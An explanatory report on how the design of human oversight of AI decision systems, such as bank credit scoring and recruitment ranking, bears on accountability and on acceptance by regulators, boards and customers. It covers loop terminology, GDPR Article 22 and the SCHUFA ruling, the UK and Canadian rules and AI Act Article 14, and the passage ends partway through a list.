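# Human oversight of AI decision systems: how its design affects accountability and acceptance by regulators, boards and customers

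## Human oversight and the people who must accept it

Human oversight of an AI decision system is the set of arrangements that let people understand, monitor, override or stop it. An AI decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions with real effects on people, money or safety. For example, it may score borrowers, read scans, rank job applicants or flag benefit claims. Companies that sell these systems and organisations that run them often answer doubts by pointing to a person who oversees the machine, and legislators have begun to require one. That assurance has to convince the regulator that may have to permit the system, the board that may have to approve it, the business that may buy it, and the members of the public who may have to live with its decisions.

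Discussing oversight requires more exact terms than the popular phrase "a human in the loop", because a person can be present without affecting any decision. A single loan application can introduce most of these terms.

### One loan application, four arrangements

A woman applies to her bank for a €15,000 loan. The bank's software reads her income and repayment history, calculates a risk score and recommends refusal. The next step depends on where in the process the bank has placed people to oversee the software.

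If the bank requires approval of each decision, no letter goes out until a loan officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. If the bank relies on monitoring, the refusal goes out at the end of the day unless an officer watching the queue stops it. Under aggregate review, a credit manager studies monthly refusal and default rates and can move the cut-off score for later applicants, but nobody looks at this application. If the bank offers only a human appeal, the refusal takes effect, and a person reopens the file if the applicant asks.

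Approval, monitoring and aggregate review are usually called human in the loop, on the loop and over the loop. Appeal has no loop label. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe how each of the first three tends to fail. Approval gives the tightest control but the slowest service, and reviewers begin to rubber-stamp decisions as volume rises. Monitoring keeps the service fast but depends on people staying vigilant, and their vigilance fades. Aggregate review can handle any volume, but reviewers detect harm to individuals late. They recommend combining the three according to the stakes, so that a person approves credit above a set value or for vulnerable borrowers, while other credit decisions receive lighter supervision.

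Other authorities use the same words differently. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, puts "over the loop" and "on the loop" in one category, in which a supervisor can take over when something goes wrong. It uses "out of the loop" for systems whose decisions nobody can override. One example is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. Grab classed its system as out of the loop but continued to review the model's performance, which is close to what the credit manager does and what Darapaneni and colleagues would call over the loop. A buyer who reads only the label in a sales document cannot know which arrangement the seller means.

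*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three separate traditions: aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to the metaphor. Early engineering diagrams of remotely controlled machines showed a loop in which sensors sent information in and instructions went back to the moving parts, but a loan decision has no such return path. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for loop language that reassures people without showing that the human has any effect. They advise anyone who meets the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what the evidence for it is.

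### Necessary links and outside correctors

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose describing a person's role by what the person causes, rather than by where the person stands in the process, as the loop labels do. Their test is counterfactual and can be applied to the bank by supposing that the loan officer is absent. If the bank could then make no decision, the officer's role is constitutive, which Baum and Laux compare to a gate. If the bank would still make decisions, but the officer could have stopped or changed one by being present, the role is corrective, which they compare to a switch.

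The difference is easy to miss because engineers usually rank automation by degree. On the scale that Baum and Laux discuss, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. The levels are adjacent, but at level 6 the computer can act without any response from the human.

On this test the approving officer is a necessary link, while the monitoring officer and the credit manager are both correctors. The monitoring officer can change the current applicant's result, whereas the credit manager reviews decisions periodically and can only change how the system treats later applicants. This difference does not depend on how many hours pass, since a bank that holds each day's refusals overnight for an officer to check still allows correction in time. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form, in which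 someone sets limits on a live system in advance, such as barring automatic refusals above a certain sum, and revises them with experience. Appeal does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It can change the applicant's own result, which periodic review cannot, but only after the refusal has taken effect and only for people who ask.

A person can be a necessary step in a decision without being an overseer. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer at a finance company who receives about 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing system, some of them to freeze a customer's account. An eight-hour day without a break leaves 96 seconds for each. Nothing happens without the reviewer's click, so the role is constitutive. But Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone the organisation has systematically prepared, and placed, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene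 where that would substantially reduce its risks. The click doesn't show that the reviewer was prepared or paying attention. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 14 of the EU's AI Act likewise calls for a human who is able to override, and mere presence does not satisfy it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements for a human reviewer from earlier work, namely causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. At the finance company, the reviewer would need to be able to change the result, know enough about the customer and the model to recognise a bad proposal, still be alert at the two-hundredth file, and want to catch errors more than to clear the queue.

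Two people in the same position may also reach their views in different ways. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have formed the same judgement independently of the system. An officer who reads the payslips before looking at the score could have done so, but one who sees only the score and a ranked list of reasons has little basis for contradicting it, even without automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

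Unlike Baum and Laux, PDPC counts approval of each decision as active oversight, as does most everyday usage. The disagreement is partly verbal, since Baum and Laux accept that one person can both run the process and oversee it. They consider this a design problem, however, because someone who must act for the work to get done loses critical distance. One remedy is to have an independent person elsewhere in the organisation examine patterns across many decisions. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide oversight similarly. At the bank, an officer would correct single applications, an analyst would watch the model for drift, and a compliance officer could order changes when the lending broke a rule. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Isabella Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships between professional users, developers and affected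 people. On her account, even with a good screen, a loan officer who never speaks to the model's builders or to refused applicants is badly placed to oversee the model.

### When oversight begins

Built-in oversight is what an organisation designs and puts in place before first using the system on real cases. Later oversight is what it adds only after that point, either as planned or because complaints, failures or an official order forced it to.

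Oversight is built-in if it is in place by the system's first real case and later if it is added afterward, regardless of when the human acts on a given decision. An appeals desk that opens on the same morning as the lending software is built-in oversight, although it deals only with decisions already made. If the bank adds an approval step after a newspaper exposes wrongful refusals, that step is later oversight, even though it comes before each new decision.

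The timing of human intervention matters for a different reason. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, discusses sampling, in which staff check only some decisions because they cannot check them all. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that these checks come after the decisions have taken effect, so the harm may already have happened, and that errors in unsampled cases may go unnoticed. A bank could build in sampling from the first day and still discover a wrongful refusal too late to help the applicant.

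Some measures are partly built in and partly added later. Suppose the bank installs an override button and a decision log before launch but hires its six planned reviewers four months after launch. The button and the log are built-in, but the review is later oversight, because for four months nobody was there to use the button and the system processed applications without human review. A similar gap can occur when a developer ships software with an override function to a lender that assigns nobody to use it. In such cases, the date when a trained person could first change a result is more informative than the date on the plan.

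### What acceptance means, and what each party can see

Acceptance means that a regulator permits a system, a board approves it, or a customer is willing to buy it, use it or submit to it. "Customer" covers both the business that buys the software and the person whose application it decides, though their situations are very different.

| Party | What acceptance consists of | What the party can usually see of the oversight |
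|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Permitting the system, or allowing it to stay in use | Technical documentation, logs, accounts of how the organisation governs the system |
| Board | Approving deployment and continued use | Management reports: override rates, errors found, audit results |
| Business buyer | Signing and renewing the contract | The seller's documents and the contract's terms on who intervenes and when |
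| Person subject to the decision | Applying, using the service, or submitting to the result | The result, sometimes an explanation and a route of appeal |

Regulators, boards and customers see evidence of oversight more often than they see the overseer at work. Even regulators often see it only indirectly. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that under the AI Act the pre-market check is internal for most high-risk categories, so the organisation under scrutiny has written much of what the regulator reads.

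A board has the best access to numbers, if it asks for them. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes measures of error detection and override frequency, regular reports of them to management, and audits of decision logs. The numbers need interpretation. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This could mean that the tool was very good or that the officers accepted its recommendations without thinking. A high override rate is also a concern, because the EDPS considers a system that often needs human correction to be badly designed and says it should not be in use. To tell these possibilities apart, the board needs to know how often the reviewers were right.

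Business buyers depend heavily on their contracts for human oversight. The EU has postponed the AI Act's main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and until then, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. A lender that buys scoring software can require specific response times, staffing levels and a right to inspect the logs, none of which the words "human in the loop" guarantee.

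Of the people who must accept human oversight, applicants see the least of it. EDPS notes that they may not know they face an automated decision. A refusal letter rarely shows whether an officer reviewed the file, or for how long. Applicants who need the money and have nowhere else to go may submit to the process, but that is a weak form of acceptance. Johann Laux, whose proposals EDPS describes, would have organisations disclose whether their oversight is genuine or symbolic and share the results of tests on how well their overseers perform. This would give outsiders firmer grounds than a label for accepting or rejecting the oversight.

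### Accountability, and three questions to keep apart

Accountability requires an identifiable person or body to answer for a decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on large language models, breaks this relationship into five elements, all of which are necessary: actor, forum, standards, process and implications. For the refused loan, the actor might be the bank, the forum a financial ombudsman, the standards lending law, the process a formal complaint, and the implication an order to pay compensation.

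Records make this possible. *Accountability Capture* (2025) says record-keeping supports accountability when the records help an actor give an account to a forum. It covers demands that come from law or regulation as well as those from within the organisation. If the bank kept no note of what the officer saw and why they agreed, the ombudsman has little to question.

Oversight and accountability are therefore different things. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that oversight is a control the organisation must operate, while accountability stays with the organisation and does not pass to the individual reviewer. This remains a proposition because no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that delegates a task to an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's proposals. Adding reviewers can make responsibility less clear. When Gaube and colleagues applied their documentation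 template to a hiring system, they found that having two formally designated overseers created a risk that neither would take responsibility.

We can ask of any system whether the people who must accept it do so, whether the oversight reduces errors, and whether anyone has to answer for the result. The answers can differ, and the roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish in *Humans in the Loop* help to show why. A human may be there to correct errors and bias, to justify decisions, to protect the dignity of the people affected, or to carry accountability. Someone who fills one of these roles well may be useless in another. For example, an officer who courteously explains refusals may leave applicants feeling fairly treated without ever changing an outcome.

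The bank could score well on any one question and badly on the others. If officers approve decisions mechanically, it may satisfy its regulator and its board while every error passes through. If a skilled analyst adjusts the model each month, it may prevent hundreds of wrongful refusals without any applicant hearing about it. It could also run the whole process automatically and still be accountable, if a named executive had to justify refusals to an ombudsman and the bank paid for the mistakes. The most troubling combination is one in which the human's presence raises acceptance and weakens accountability. Wilson and colleagues take this point from the scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight policies can "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

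Each question also needs its own evidence. Permissions, purchases and surveys can show that people accept a system, but not that its reviewers catch mistakes, which requires comparing outcomes with and without review. Accountability is hardest to observe in advance, because the real test comes when a decision has gone wrong and a forum demands an explanation.

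## When the law counts a decision as made by a person

A bank that involves a loan officer in its software's lending decisions may change the law that applies to them. If the software alone refuses a €15,000 loan, EU data protection law requires the bank to have a specific ground for automating the decision and, in most cases, to give the applicant a way to challenge it. If an officer has properly considered the application, those particular duties do not apply. The bank therefore has a reason to involve an officer and to exaggerate the officer's role.

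### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice treats this as a ban, so an organisation breaks it by taking such a decision without a valid exception, whether or not the person objects. To identify a breach, a lawyer has to establish whether there is a decision, whether it has such an effect, whether it is solely automated, whether an exception applies and, if so, which safeguards are required.

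The GDPR does not define "decision". The UK kept the wording of Article 22 when it left the EU and changed the provision only this year, so its regulator's reading of the shared terms is a useful guide. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office on automated decision-making (ADM), defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis, that may influence actions or engage a person's rights. A shop's payment system that rejects certain types of card makes no decision of its own, because a human chose the rule in advance. A lettings platform that blocks a tenancy after weighing someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour does make a decision, because it has evaluated a person. On this reading, the bank's credit score is also a decision, while applying a fixed rule against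 lending to anyone under 18 would not be.

A decision's significance depends on its consequences for the person. A legal effect changes someone's status or rights, as when an authority refuses a visa or imposes a fine. A similarly significant effect has a comparable impact on their circumstances or opportunities. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application. A film recommendation usually doesn't have such an effect. The same kind of decision can be trivial for one customer and serious for another, so the ICO advises organisations that cannot confidently identify which customers would be seriously affected to apply the safeguards to everyone.

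Most disputes about oversight concern the word "solely" in Article 22, which sets no standard for the quality of human involvement. On a literal reading, a single click by a person would be enough to avoid the article. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. They wrote that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The British regulator took the same position a year later. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains that a decision someone merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22, and that reviewers should not routinely apply the system's recommendation.

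Article 22 therefore still covers an ordinary refusal under three of the four arrangements the bank might choose. If an officer watches a queue and opens only some files, the refusals in the unopened files are solely automated. A credit manager who studies monthly figures has no part in any single refusal, and an appeals desk acts only after the refusal has taken effect. A refusal can fall outside Article 22 only if an officer has to approve each decision and really weighs the case.

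A solely automated refusal is still lawful if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so an organisation cannot rely on the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work. They accept that volume can make automation necessary, and give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post. Consent is a weak basis for automated lending decisions, because an applicant who cannot get a loan any other way has not chosen freely. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

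A bank that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards. The applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied in a way the customer could understand, and that providing a formula was not enough.

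Under Article 22, human review before a refusal takes effect may remove the decision from the ban. Review on request afterwards is a safeguard for decisions that remain subject to the ban, so a bank's appeals desk does not prove that people make its decisions.

### SCHUFA and the decision upstream

Many lenders buy credit scores from outside agencies. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay and sends it to banks, shops and phone companies. A person whom the EU Court of Justice calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment, and asked the agency to explain it. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the data elements and their weighting as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients made the decisions, not SCHUFA. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner in Hesse, who declined to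 act, and then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. It gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the bank, which generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. SCHUFA, which does know, would not have to give one.

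Whether the law counts a loan decision as the officer's own depends on how the officer uses the score. An officer who reads payslips and bank statements, and regularly lends to people with low scores when the other evidence supports it, is not drawing strongly on the score. If the officer refuses everyone below a threshold, the credit agency took the decisive step when it produced the score, and the officer's signature does not turn the score into a human decision. Later human review can still matter after SCHUFA, but only by making the score less decisive in practice.

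The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A high rate of agreement between scores and outcomes suggests strong reliance but, as with Spain's VioGén system, the evidence is ambiguous. The ruling also makes a credit agency's legal position depend on how its clients use the scores, which it may be unable to observe. An agency could ask lenders to promise that they weigh other evidence, but somebody would have to check that assurance of human involvement too.

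Credit agencies also have trouble finding an exception, because they usually have no contract with the people they score. That leaves consent or a national law. Germany had a provision on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court. The Court of Justice's reasoning about credit scores probably extends to other companies that sell risk scores as a service, such as fraud or tenant checks. It fits less well where a supplier provides software that the bank runs on its own data, because the bank then produces the score.

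### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The Commission's reasoning appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a negotiating draft that member states discussed in February. To give organisations more legal certainty, the Commission wanted the law to state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It also wanted to relax the contract exception so that organisations could automate a decision even when a human could make it.

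At present, the bank has to explain why a loan officer could not reasonably make the decision. Under the Commission's wording, it would only have to show that a decision on creditworthiness is necessary for the loan contract. A bank with several equally effective automated methods should still use the least intrusive one, but it would not have to consider whether a loan officer could decide instead. The applicant would keep her rights to human intervention and to contest the result, so human involvement would move from before the decision to after it.

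EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the amendments to past workplace cases and concluded that Uber, for example, would have had a stronger defence. EDRi's warning is a prediction, and the study is a legal thought experiment commissioned by a trade union body, so neither can show how many organisations would dismiss their reviewers. But both follow fairly directly from the wording of the amendments, because the amendments remove an argument that people can now use against automation.

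Member states were sceptical early on. The February draft dropped both the rewrite of Article 22 and the recital explaining it, leaving the existing text unchanged (EDRi, *Assessment of the first draft*). The Council, which represents the member states, announced its final negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Neither White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* nor Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) lists a change to Article 22 among the main points of that position. This is consistent with the deletion having survived, but press summaries of a long legal text cannot confirm it.

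The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. In *Ranking*, the Austrian privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs had tabled to the data protection and ePrivacy parts of the package. Rudl expected Parliament to agree its position in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful, because the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reports in *Digital Omnibus*, its update of 7 December 2026, that Parliament's talks have paused over a split within the EPP, its largest political group. Three-way negotiations with the Council and the Commission can begin only after Parliament agrees its position. Until those negotiations finish, the current Article 22 applies, and the Commission's wording could still return.

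### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK has already gone further than the Commission proposes. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, the old law allowed solely automated decisions only on the basis of contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. Most organisations no longer need one of these three grounds. The regulator describes the change as "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

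Article 22A defines the terms. Article 22B keeps restrictions on sensitive data. An organisation may use such data for these decisions only with explicit consent, or where a substantial public interest condition applies and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Article 22B also bars organisations from basing these decisions on a "recognised legitimate interest", a pre-approved public-interest purpose that they can rely on without weighing the effect on the individual. Under Article 22C, an organisation must tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

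A British bank can refuse loans automatically and have loan officers review only the refusals that applicants contest. Suppose it receives 10,000 applications a month and refuses 4,000. If a genuine review takes 12 minutes, reviewing every application before a decision takes 2,000 hours. If 5 per cent of refused applicants ask for a human review, and each case takes half an hour, the bank needs 100 hours. The numbers are invented, but reviewing only contested refusals would take less time at any low rate of complaint.

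The law now gives organisations more freedom to automate decisions, but it defines automation more explicitly. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, described a solely automated process as one that "excludes any human influence on the outcome", and explained separately that token involvement did not count as influence. Article 22A now makes this part of the definition, so a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

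### What makes involvement meaningful

In its draft guidance of 31 March 2026, the ICO gives five criteria for a human reviewer, which it does not present as exhaustive. The person should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
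- take into account the data and factors on which the decision rests

The criteria apply to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. The review also has to come before the organisation applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. On this reading, an officer who corrects a wrongful refusal the next morning has provided a remedy, but the original refusal still counts as automated. The ICO adds that organisations should record how the human was involved.

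Under data protection law, designing or building a system does not count as meaningful involvement, because that work ends before there is a decision about a real person to make. A bank may install an override button, a clear screen and a full decision log before launch, and these can help a reviewer meet the criteria. But its refusal of an application still falls under the rules for automated decisions unless a person uses these tools on that application.

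The ICO gives an example of meaningful involvement in which a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. But it sees no meaningful involvement when a retail bank's profiling system sets a customer's credit limit in real time and a person looks at the case only if the customer challenges it. Organisations will argue about the cases in between. The HR example would be much less convincing if the manager had 200 flags to clear in a morning and had never declined to issue a warning, yet the draft criteria include no minimum time or expected rate of disagreement. The finance reviewer with 96 seconds for each proposal could have authority, training and access to the data but still lack the time to use them.

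Organisations apply the standard unevenly, according to evidence cited in the draft impact assessment that accompanies the guidance (ICO, 2026). The consultation on the guidance closed on 29 May 2026, but as of June ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still presented the text as a draft and stated that the regulator "will develop" a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. A code would carry more weight than guidance because courts must take its relevant provisions into account. Until one exists, the five criteria show how the regulator is likely to judge a case, but a court could read Article 22A differently.

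Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since pressed for a demanding reading. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, it found that "The mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick's summary of the committee's reasoning in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. This independence goes beyond the ICO's five criteria. An officer who sees the score before anything else could meet them all and still fail the committee's standard, if the officer's opinion is only a reaction to the score.

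Crick, who advises a government department on science but wrote in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act within the time available. This requirement would deal with the 96-second reviewer more directly than the regulator's draft does.

The committee's finding has no legal force. The committee also recommended an AI bill and prior approval for high-risk systems, which would make the quality of oversight a condition of entering the market. The government had two months to respond, and according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed with no commitments.

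### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's federal government bases its rules for automated decisions on what is at stake. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019, binds federal departments but not private companies such as banks. It covers technology that "assists or replaces" the judgement of human decision-makers, so it still applies when an official makes the final choice.

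Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. Level I covers decisions with little or no impact, whose effects are brief and reversible. At Level II the effects are moderate and likely to be reversible, at Level III they are high and hard to reverse, and at Level IV they are very high and irreversible. Software may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II. At Levels III and IV, the process must include specific points of human intervention, and a human must make the final decision. The head of the department must approve Level III systems, and the Treasury Board must approve Level IV systems.

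The Canadian approach avoids a weakness of Article 22, which applies the same threshold to a small loan and a disability benefit decision once both count as significant. It also defines the human role before deployment, when the department can still recruit and train people for it. But requiring a human to make the final decision doesn't guarantee that the official has the time or knowledge to disagree with the system.

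Safeguards can also reduce the human involvement that the directive requires. The questionnaire awards points for measures that lower risk, including a way for people to override the system and a log of each override. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the available points gets a 15 per cent deduction from its impact score. Level III begins just above 50 per cent, so a system that scores 55 per cent before the deduction can drop to Level II, where no human has to make the decision. That may be sensible if the safeguards work, but a department earns points for having an override whether or not anyone uses it well.

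### Why "decision support" is an attractive label

When legal duties depend on who made the decision, organisations benefit from describing their software as an adviser. A lender that calls its scoring model "decision support" is claiming that a person decides and that Article 22 therefore does not apply. This claim is easy to make, but it is true only if trained staff have time to consider each file. Suppliers also benefit, because a tool that only supports decisions is easier to sell to a cautious legal department. The UK regulator's review of recruitment tools found many employers describing tools this way when the tools were making the decisions in practice.

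The incentive can do some good, because a bank that escapes Article 22 by giving competent officers real control over its lending has done what the authorities hoped it would. But neither the applicant nor the regulator can easily tell a careful review from a quick click, so the quick click, which costs the bank less, can win the same acceptance, at least until somebody investigates.

How much an organisation gains from the label depends on the rules that apply to it:

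| Rules | What the organisation avoids if a person decides | Where the label can fail |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The ban, the need for an exception, and the linked safeguards | The reviewer lacks authority or competence, or the lender draws strongly on a bought-in score |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | The four safeguards and the limits on sensitive data | The involvement was not meaningful, or came after the decision took effect |
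| Canada's directive | Nothing, because it covers systems that assist | The incentive is to report a lower impact level instead |

The UK reform has weakened banks' incentive to claim that a person made the decision on an ordinary loan, because a bank that admits to automation no longer has to find an exception that permits it. The incentive remains strong where a system uses health data or other sensitive information, because admitting to automation there may make the whole process unlawful.

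An applicant can be worse off when a bank falsely presents an automated refusal as a human decision than when it admits that software refused her. If the bank admits this, she can demand a human review and contest the result. She loses those particular rights if the bank says that an officer refused her, although the officer may have spent only seconds on the file. To claim them, she would first have to prove that the officer did not meaningfully review her file, using records that the bank holds.

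The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A timestamped entry reading "approved by officer" is very weak evidence of compliance. More persuasive records would show what the officer saw and in what order, how long the file was open, what evidence the officer considered besides the score, and how often officers reached a different result from the system. A bank can collect this information from the first day only if it designs the system to record it.

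## The European duty to design oversight in before sale

The EU's AI Act makes some of that preparation a legal duty. The provider, which develops a high-risk AI system and puts it on the market, must design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer, which uses the system, must assign people to oversee it. Both duties apply whether the software or a person makes the final decision, so a lender that avoids Article 22 of the GDPR by having a loan officer make the final decision is still subject to the AI Act.

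A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device, or because its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed purposes fall into eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, policing and access to essential services. They include scoring loan applicants and ranking job applicants. The EU has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems, so no authority has yet enforced them.

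### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act contains the design duty. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* shows that this year's amendments left the wording unchanged.

Its first paragraph requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its interface, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A thorough review of the model before launch would not be enough, because the overseer must be able to act once real cases arrive.

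Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. A provider therefore can't excuse poor training data by saying that a recruiter will check the results.

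Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and specifies who may carry it out. Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the system must give its overseers. The right-hand column below shows what each could mean in software that ranks job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A possible version in recruitment software |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The recruiter knows that the tool handles career gaps badly, and gets an alert if scores suddenly shift |
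| Remain aware of automation bias | Training includes cases in which the top-ranked candidate was unsuitable |
| Interpret the output correctly | The screen explains whether a score of 82 is a probability, a percentile or a points total |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview someone the tool ranked 300th |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop function suspends the ranking and lists applications by date of arrival |

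The provider must enable people to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate". The first four paragraphs of Article 14 don't require a person to approve each result. Software that rejects applicants automatically could comply with the article if a recruiter can monitor it and step in, although Article 22 of the GDPR might still prohibit the rejections. In Baum and Laux's terms, the Act requires a corrector here and lets the provider add a gate.

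Paragraph 5 requires a human check before the deployer acts on a system's output, but only for remote biometric identification. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. If a stadium's cameras match a spectator to a list of banned fans, the stewards must wait until two trained people have each compared the images. The rule does not cover a border gate that only compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport, because the gate verifies an identity she has claimed.

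EU or national lawmakers can lift the two-person requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. This exemption can remove the second check where a mistake would do the most harm, because a false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

### Identified before sale, even if carried out later

Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system, where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It has to identify all of these measures before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. A company that sells a ranking tool therefore can't leave each employer to work out suitable supervision for itself.

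A provider would find it difficult to build in no oversight measures and leave them all to its customers, although the words "either one or both", read alone, would allow this. Under the rest of the article, overseers need a suitable interface and a way to stop the system, and an employer usually can't add these to software it has bought.

The Act requires the provider to identify oversight measures before the sale, which may be long before anyone carries them out. An employer that started using the tool before training any recruiters would breach its own duties, even if the provider had met its deadline. Article 14 doesn't prevent an employer from devising a better check after six months of use, but that would not cure any failure by the provider to identify adequate measures before the sale.

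### Why adding a recruiter does not change the class

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid these duties on the grounds that a recruiter makes the final choice. An Annex III classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which a person's involvement doesn't change. The Commission regards human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems, so having it can't be a reason to drop the classification.

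One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces lists such as "top 5 candidates". Recruiters can review, override or supplement its recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions and could place women or candidates with disabilities lower. In another example, a background-check tool labels applicants as low, medium or high risk. Human review is formally part of the process, but the Commission classes the tool as high-risk because its output heavily influences who advances. The "decision support" label can take a lender outside Article 22, but it does much less to keep a tool out of the high-risk category.

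Careful drafting does little to help a seller avoid this duty either. The European Commission would judge intended purpose from the instructions, contracts and advertising together, so a seller could not exclude recruitment in its terms of service while promoting the product to recruiters. It also could not avoid the duty by splitting a ranking tool into harmless-looking modules, because the guidelines treat modules that jointly influence a decision as one system.

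Human involvement has a limited role under Article 6(3), which the Commission calls the filter. A provider can exempt an Annex III system if the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, for example by making a finished text clearer without changing its conclusion
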